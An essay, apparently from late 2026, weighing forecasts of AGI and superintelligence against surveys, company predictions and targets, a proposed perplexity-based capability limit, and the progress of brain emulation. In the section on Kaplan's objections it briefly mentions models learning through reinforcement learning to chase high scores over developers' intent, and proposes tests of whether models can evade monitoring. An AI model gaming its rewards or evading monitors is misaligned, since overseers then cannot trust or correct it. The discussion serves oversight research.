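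Most other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone, including AI experts and especially superforecasters, expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. METR's estimate also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI 2027 model is useful for showing which assumptions lead to which dates, but its record gives little reason to trust any particular year it predicts.

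### What would count against the forecast in 2027

The earliest test of the forecast is how much AI speeds up progress. By the group's figures, progress went from 1.2 times normal speed in May 2026 to 1.7 times in November, so the gain over normal speed grew 3.5-fold in six months. If the gain kept growing at that rate, progress would be about 3.4 times as fast as normal by May 2027. A figure still near 1.7 in mid-2027 would be strong evidence against a SAR that year.

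A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to complete nearly all research tasks without help. OpenAI's data on its own research shows that in October 2026 its agents still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam calculates that, by this kind of measure, the task lengths AI 2027 forecast at 80% reliability are more than 100 times too long. If that gap is still widening in late 2027, the forecasters will have relied too much on benchmarks.

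If there is no SAR by the end of 2027, that would count against all the authors, though how much depends on how confident they were. Their forecast for TED-AI is harder to judge, because an event with a chance near 50% could easily happen or not. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the automated coder is easier to check, because he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030.

The forecast applies only if development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make it untestable. Companies might disagree about whether a delay was deliberate. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones, since it can keep both. The group could make its forecast easier to check by stating now what share of research tasks AI must complete alone, and by what month.

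## Dates and targets given by researchers, forecasters and companies

The AI Futures Project publishes the calculations behind its dates. Most other forecasters give only a year or a percentage, often in answer to someone else's question, so anyone using their forecasts has to check the question's wording and the forecaster's record.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Their survey was still the most recent large survey of experts in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. But it is already dated, because the best model when the respondents answered was GPT-4, which has a time horizon of a few minutes.

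Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, that is, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave a probability for each of several years, and others gave a year for each of several probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in their survey a year earlier.

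Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average estimate reached a 50% chance in 2116, which is 69 years after the date for tasks. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

According to the RAND study, which language models drafted and researchers then checked, the later date also requires economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The date is more likely later because the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. People can think of what would be hard for a machine about surgery much more easily than about "every task".

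The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled expectation, so the year 2047 is weak evidence about when such machines will arrive. The change between the two surveys is better evidence, because Grace and colleagues asked the same questions both times and both dates moved earlier (the date for occupations had been 2164). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

Older surveys are hard to compare with this one because their targets differ. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do the work of most human professions as well as a typical person. In an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace's group deliberately chose the more demanding target of every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019.

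| Asked in | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Survey dates also depend on who responds. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most-cited authors in AI. The AGI group also had the highest response rate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) adds that AGI specialists gave the earliest dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so a survey that reaches more of them will produce earlier dates.

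Leading researchers outside that group were much more cautious. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton. None expected it within ten years, and 92.5% said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. They have been right about the first ten years. The 25 years run until 2041, so superintelligence in the near term, by 2036, would prove almost all of them wrong.

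### Expert panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same few hundred specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The first results, from November 2025, included a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much.

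The experts gave the rapid scenario 23% on average and the slow one 28%, with most of the rest on a moderate scenario. They were predicting what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so these figures are not quite probabilities. They answered a year before the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic.

The site Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, states its conditions in much more detail. One of its questions is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A single system has to meet four conditions:

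- pass a two-hour conversation test in which expert judges try to tell it from a person;
- put together a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

According to the RAND study, estimates of the time until AGI based on thresholds like these fell from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, even when they included robotics. That would put AGI at around 2030.

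The question's precise conditions make it easy to settle, but its definition can go out of date. Exams and interview problems looked like strong tests of general ability when the question was written, and leading models now do both easily. A system could meet all four conditions and still fail half of its freelance projects, or prove famous theorems and be unable to build the car. Metaculus forecasters can also be slow to react, as they were with the Riemann hypothesis.

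### Christiano's one in three

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the chance of superintelligence within a year was "something like maybe a 1/3", provided nobody slows development down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in full in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

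His two main reasons are METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed and the sudden run of mathematical results in October, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked a Toronto audience what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He regards machine learning as similar to mathematics but "messier" and more limited by computing power, though companies are also investing far more in automating it.

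Both reasons have weaknesses. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The comparison with mathematics holds only if the need for experiments does not slow AI down much. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) notes that he speaks only for himself, and a warning that AI might overthrow a government within a year does little to promote OpenAI.

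Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. That is a good reason to move his dates earlier, but he could also overcorrect. Mowshowitz shares most of his concerns and thinks everyone should treat superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some people have started to expect it.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed a half-life for AI agents, is far less certain. His 80% range for AGI runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *monday ai radar 18*, a newsletter from March 2026. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 17 years, or 2043, with a little over a one-third chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and about a 2% chance within one year. These figures depend on the assumed shape, since Ord gave only the range, and his estimate came several months before the autumn's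 results. Still, the estimates show how a cautious forecaster can take near-term AGI seriously while disagreeing sharply with Christiano about 2027.

The coming year will test the two views less well than one might hope. Suppose someone finds a one-in-three chance and a 2% chance equally credible today. If superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, the weight on Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to

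0.667 / (0.667 + 0.98) ≈ 40%

If superintelligence does arrive, the weight should rise to 94%. A year without it would therefore not show that Christiano was foolish, and no one can judge his calibration on this subject without a longer series of his forecasts.

### Failed predictions, old and new

Experts have made confident predictions since artificial intelligence research began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In 1985 computers still could not reliably recognise a cup on a table, and in the mid-1990s the problem Minsky described was still far from solved.

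Simon and Minsky could point to programs that already did part of what they predicted, such as proving theorems in logic, playing draughts and solving algebra problems. But these programs mostly searched through possibilities, whose number explodes as problems get bigger, and nobody had measured how performance changed as tasks became longer or messier. Today's forecasters have years of such measurements, which is the main reason not to dismiss their forecasts just because Simon's was wrong. Not everyone in the field shared Simon's optimism. When Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London in 1972, most correctly said that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

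Heads of AI companies now make most of the best-known predictions. The table marks a selection of them as of December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Early to mid-2030s | Not due |
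| Sam Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry |
| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems with original insights in 2026 | End of 2026 | Right in mathematics |
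| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Robots doing real-world tasks in 2027 | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years | February 2036 | Not due |

Musk, who runs xAI, has the worst forecasting record here. At the end of 2025, the best AI agents could finish only a few percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so AI was not smarter than every person by any broad definition.

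Altman, the head of OpenAI, tends to hedge. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI στρέφει την προσοχή του στην Τεχνητή «υπερ-νοημοσύνη»* reports his January 2025 post, which said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term, and repeats his earlier remark that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Two thousand days from September 2024 would end in early 2030 and four thousand in late 2035, so the phrase covers much of the near term. Agents joined the workforce in 2025 in the sense that many programmers used them, but they could do few other jobs from start to finish.

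Altman's best prediction so far dates from June 2025, when he set out what he expected in 2026, 2027 and 2030, as Euro2day's *Άλτμαν* describes. He expected AI to produce original insights in 2026, and that year's mathematical proofs clearly count. His forecast for 2030, that intelligence and energy will be abundant, is too vague to judge.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says his forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true at his own company. He admits that it had not come true everywhere and thinks people read too much into it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, replies that the forecast was still clearly wrong. Amodei had extended what he saw at a company full of AI specialists to programmers everywhere, most of whom adopted the tools more slowly. The same mistake could affect AGI forecasts based on how useful AI is inside AI companies.

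Amodei's more important forecast is a "country of geniuses in a data centre", meaning many copies of an AI that matches or exceeds the best experts in most fields. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems of roughly this kind in late 2026 or early 2027. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis fits the description, but its failures on Epoch AI's office tasks do not, and only a few months remain. In February 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching this level within ten years, and named work that is hard to verify as a reason for doubt. Even if AI never reaches it, he expects AI to do all the work that can be verified.

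Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. His colleague Shane Legg wrote in 2011 that human-level AI would arrive around 2028, and more than a decade later he still gave even odds of it arriving by then. He settled on that date before large language models existed, so he cannot have based it on their success.

The specific predictions about AI's abilities have been more accurate than the sweeping ones, but there are too few to support a strong conclusion. Most of the forecasts relevant to this question have target dates between 2027 and 2036.

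### Commercial interests and changing definitions

Executives have a reason to predict AGI soon, because investors will pay more for a share in a company that may build it. But they can also have a reason to lower expectations, because a company that promises too much risks disappointing its customers within months. Two weeks after Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he responded to excessive excitement about a rumoured breakthrough by telling his followers to "cut your expectations 100x", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

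People who stand to gain from a claim may still be right, but their interest is a reason to check it. Academic researchers, who have less to gain, also moved their dates earlier between 2022 and 2023. Sceptics can have interests too, such as a company that sells a rival approach. The most useful check is whether people say the same thing when a false statement would harm them, for example in a prospectus or a bet.

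Changing definitions can also alter what a prediction means after someone has made it. OpenAI has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to Liberal.gr, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also defined it financially, as AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a very profitable chatbot could count as AGI without being able to do most jobs, while a brilliant research system that earned little would not. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

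Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. Christiano's is an AI that can defeat governments. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. Depending on the definition, the same forecaster could reasonably give dates many years apart. The essay also gives reasons why the step up from AGI might be slow, such as that training data written by people helps an AI reach the human level more than it helps the AI go beyond it.

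### Company targets

A company's target differs from a prediction because the company is spending money to meet it. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. The announcement is good evidence on the fourth of the five questions, whether there is a funded effort with dated goals.

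It is much weaker on the fifth question, what result would show failure. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had met the intern goal. A month later its agents still failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Both can be true, since a human intern also fails at many things, but OpenAI set the goal and judged for itself when it was met. For the 2028 target to be a real test, the company would need to state in advance which research the system must do, how often it must succeed and who will judge.

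On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He added that for two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company. His reason is that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

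Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as marketing by a company that had gone public eleven days earlier. Its strongest point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can monitor the new one. But it also finds that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and concludes that something probably was delayed. A real delay would show that Anthropic takes its own forecasts seriously enough to accept a disadvantage, but not that the forecasts are right.

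### A limit measured by perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal titled *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They also disclose that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security.

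To measure how close a model is to a limit, they suggest perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and only the probability p of the token that actually comes next counts. Over n tokens,

perplexity = (1 / (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>))<sup>1/n</sup>

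Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token sentence probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 60%, 40%, 90% and 30% would have a perplexity of about 2.0, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

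Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the pretraining loss because they measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki published the company's figures, with its own code as the test text.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
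| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard. The differences look small, but each came with abilities that earlier models did not have. Pachocki expects more new abilities at the next level but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining, as it did in mathematics, as early as 2027.

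Perplexity can be measured and follows a trend, but nobody knows how to predict a model's abilities from it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reprints a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which score. Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power had the same weakness. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, and Pachocki does not know how much. As models approach that limit, smaller and smaller improvements in the score could correspond to larger gains in ability.

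Perplexity is also a poor measure for a limit that is supposed to be relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure AI became superhuman years ago, when it could barely write a working program. A perplexity limit can therefore compare models with each other but cannot show how far they are above or below a person.

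### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but he sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

He mainly objects that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with their AECI scores.

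| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

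Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecast of AI's abilities based on that curve alone would have predicted very little progress during a period when METR's time horizons went from minutes to hours. The loss has since been falling quickly again, although Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

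Kaplan also expects companies to game the number once it is used to limit what they may build. Limits on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Kaplan's worries, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. They might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

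He would instead combine several measures, including benchmark scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors in the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. A combination of measures would be harder to game than a single number but harder to agree on, because each measure needs its own threshold.

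PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Each company uses its own test text, and models divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki accepts that comparing scores is difficult but thinks companies could do it if they agreed to be open about their figures. He has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for adopting it.

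## Copying a brain into a computer

The forecasts and targets discussed so far concern AI that companies train on data. In whole-brain emulation, researchers would instead map one particular brain in enough detail for a computer model to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

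Researchers in the field distinguish emulation from simulation, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did in their 2008 roadmap. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate that person's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

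### From tissue to a running model

1. Scientists record the living brain, either with electrodes or by making active neurons glow under a microscope. The recordings help to set up the model and later to test it.
2. After the animal's death, they fix the brain chemically and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it.
3. An electron microscope images every section finely enough to show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
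4. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which they call proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses.
5. Modellers infer how each cell and synapse behaves.
6. They run the model, preferably in a simulated body, so that its movements change what it senses.
7. They compare it with the animal's behaviour, with recordings they did not use to build it, and with what happens when they switch particular neurons on or off.

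Nobody has a reliable method for the fifth step. The usual model of the fly brain treats every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, with a voltage v that follows

20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 mV − v) + g

Here −52 millivolts is the resting voltage and g is the incoming signal, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time it fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to a connected neuron's g for every synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if its neurotransmitter is inhibitory. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The model uses the same 20 milliseconds for every cell and the same 0.275 millivolts for every synapse, though real ones vary widely.

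### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records the number of synapses but not their strength. It also omits the brain's ongoing activity, the changes that come with learning, and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond). Many also omit gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells.

Leaving one kind of connection out of a connectome can stop a simulated circuit from working, as happened with the fly's escape jump. In the living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the motor neuron for the jump muscle through gap junctions, which the connectome omits. It shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons, and when Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled the wiring in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, the signal did not get through. After they added a link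 equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did. They knew what to add because biologists had already studied this circuit in detail, which is not true of most circuits in any brain.

### The worm

The millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through images of several worms. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but the signals run only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm (2024) also sends signals back from the body. It models 136 of the neurons in detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical source.

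Zanichelli and colleagues blame a lack of data more than a lack of computing power. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons at once. Scientists have measured the electrical properties of only a few cells, so modellers borrow values from other species. One team stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such chemicals, called neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

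These failures are weaker evidence about larger brains than they seem, because many of the worm's neurons use graded voltages instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in flies and mammals, and the worm relies unusually heavily on chemical signalling. But the failures show that a complete wiring diagram can exist for decades without leading to an emulation.

### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the brain with the simple neuron model above and predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions. This is a real success because the model had only one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse.

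In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated fly body. A video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds, the system reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and passes those commands to controllers that engineers had already trained to move like a fly. The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns or grooms, but the controllers determine how its legs move. The company calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

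*The digital sphinx*, by Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington, shows that such a video proves little. The team connected the worm's wiring to a fly's body through an artificial neural network and trained that network until the body walked. A worm has no legs, so fly-like walking cannot show that the model contains a fly's brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy".

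In October, Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training any part of their model. It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, and two fixed rules connect it to the body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, the fly reached only 18%, which suggested that navigation depended on the real wiring.

A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced the navigation to one of the rules. The rule compares the odour on the fly's two sides and steers, while the network supplies a single number for how attractive the odour is. With the rule switched off, the intact fly found 1.9 of the 32 sources, no more than by wandering at random. With the rule on but the number fixed at 1, the wiring hardly mattered:

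| Network | Sources found when the network sets the number | Sources found when the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning cells disabled | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The wiring contributes a judgement about the odour but not a method of finding it. The original paper openly states that the rule computes the turn, so the two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest.

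Muñoz Arias also tested what the wiring does without such help, using one female and one male connectome. In both, sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, and a leg resisted when pushed. The leg circuits could produce a stepping rhythm, but only in a simpler model without individual spikes. Neither connectome could hold the body upright or coordinate six legs, and in free flight the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second.

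The simulated fly also had trouble learning. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses while it smelled an odour, as dopamine does in a real fly, and it began to avoid the odour. But it learned to avoid the odour almost as well when the odour was absent during training, because two-thirds of its memory cells fired all the time. It learned properly only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

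### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue comes from the MICrONS project, which published its results in April 2025. Researchers recorded 76,000 cells in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. They then cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 layers and used AI to trace the cells (Princeton University, 2025). The map contains 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and 523 million synapses. The project took more than 150 scientists over seven years, and people have proofread only part of the map so far. Because the activity and wiring come from the same animal, the map is especially useful for learning how they relate.

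The sample is 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Projects under way in 2025 were aiming for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3%. In 2023 the health charity Wellcome recommended mapping the whole brain in 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Eon is far more ambitious. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company wants to emulate all 70 million neurons of a mouse within two years, or by early 2028.

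Eon's date looks unrealistic. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* summarises Wellcome's estimate that collecting the images alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons also describes a newer route that might take about five years and cost $100 million. Even that would finish after Eon's date and produce a map, not a working model.

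### The scale of a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly brain. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030.

| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
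|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

If the price fell to $1, an ordinary research programme could afford a mouse brain, and a very large programme could afford a human brain. But mammalian neurons are much bigger and more tangled than a young fish's, so the price may not follow the trend smoothly.

Storing the images is a separate problem. The MICrONS data, which cover about one cubic millimetre of brain, fill 1.6 petabytes, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so its images would fill about 1.9 zettabytes, or nearly two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression they report, a factor of 128, would reduce this to about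 16 to 22 exabytes, which is still enormous but conceivable to store.

Microscope time is harder to reduce. Imaging a mouse brain would take twenty microscopes five years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging one in five years would take about 48,000 of the same microscopes. In 2024 Google's Viren Jain told BetaNews that mapping a human brain with the methods of the time might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years.

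Running a simple model would be easier than building it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. If human neurons needed no more, a whole human brain would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips, and the largest AI data centres have many more. The chips would still have to exchange signals fast enough, and a more detailed model of each neuron would need far more memory.

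### The 2008 roadmap, eighteen years later

Sandberg and Bostrom expected human brains to be emulated before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, and the brains of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They estimated that modelling a human brain with simple spiking neurons would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that a million-dollar machine could provide this in 2019. Frontier, the first supercomputer to officially reach that speed, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

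Computer hardware arrived late, but it is no longer the main obstacle. Brain mapping has progressed from one composite worm to several complete flies. Scientists can record about a hundred times as much data per second from a living brain as they could in 2008, but no one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the total.

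Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation has to include, and the answer could change the data and computing power required by many orders of magnitude. The roadmap's date for emulating simple mammals, in the 2030s, now depends more on this question than on the speed of computers. In May 2026 the Allen Institute suggested that emulations of small animals might be several years away and that a human one might come within the lifetime of people now alive.

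### Whether AI could shorten the path

AI has already removed much of the manual work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, which brings the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain down to about the cost of imaging it. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research group, wants to give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match up the broken pieces of a cell. It thinks barcodes and AI together could cut the total cost a hundredfold. If AI speeds up research more generally, as it has begun to do at AI companies, it could also help design microscopes and choose experiments.

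Even with free proofreading, that hundredfold saving would require much cheaper imaging. In E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome budget, a mouse connectome costs $8 billion to $22 billion, and removing proofreading entirely would still leave about $1.1 billion in imaging and processing costs.

The stronger objection concerns the fifth step, inferring how cells behave. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the main need is for "more and higher quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms. An AI cannot deduce a synapse's strength from an image that lacks that information, and experiments on living animals take time however clever their designer is. Zanichelli and colleagues propose getting round this by learning how structure determines behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure nearly everything, then applying the findings to mammals. AI is well suited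 to finding such a relationship if the data exist, but nobody knows whether one learned from a fly would hold for a person.

A complete mouse connectome seems likely by the end of 2036 if someone pays for it, and a good emulation of a fly brain seems possible. Emulating a human brain by then would probably require AI far beyond today's, in which case superintelligence would have arrived first.

### A human mind on new hardware

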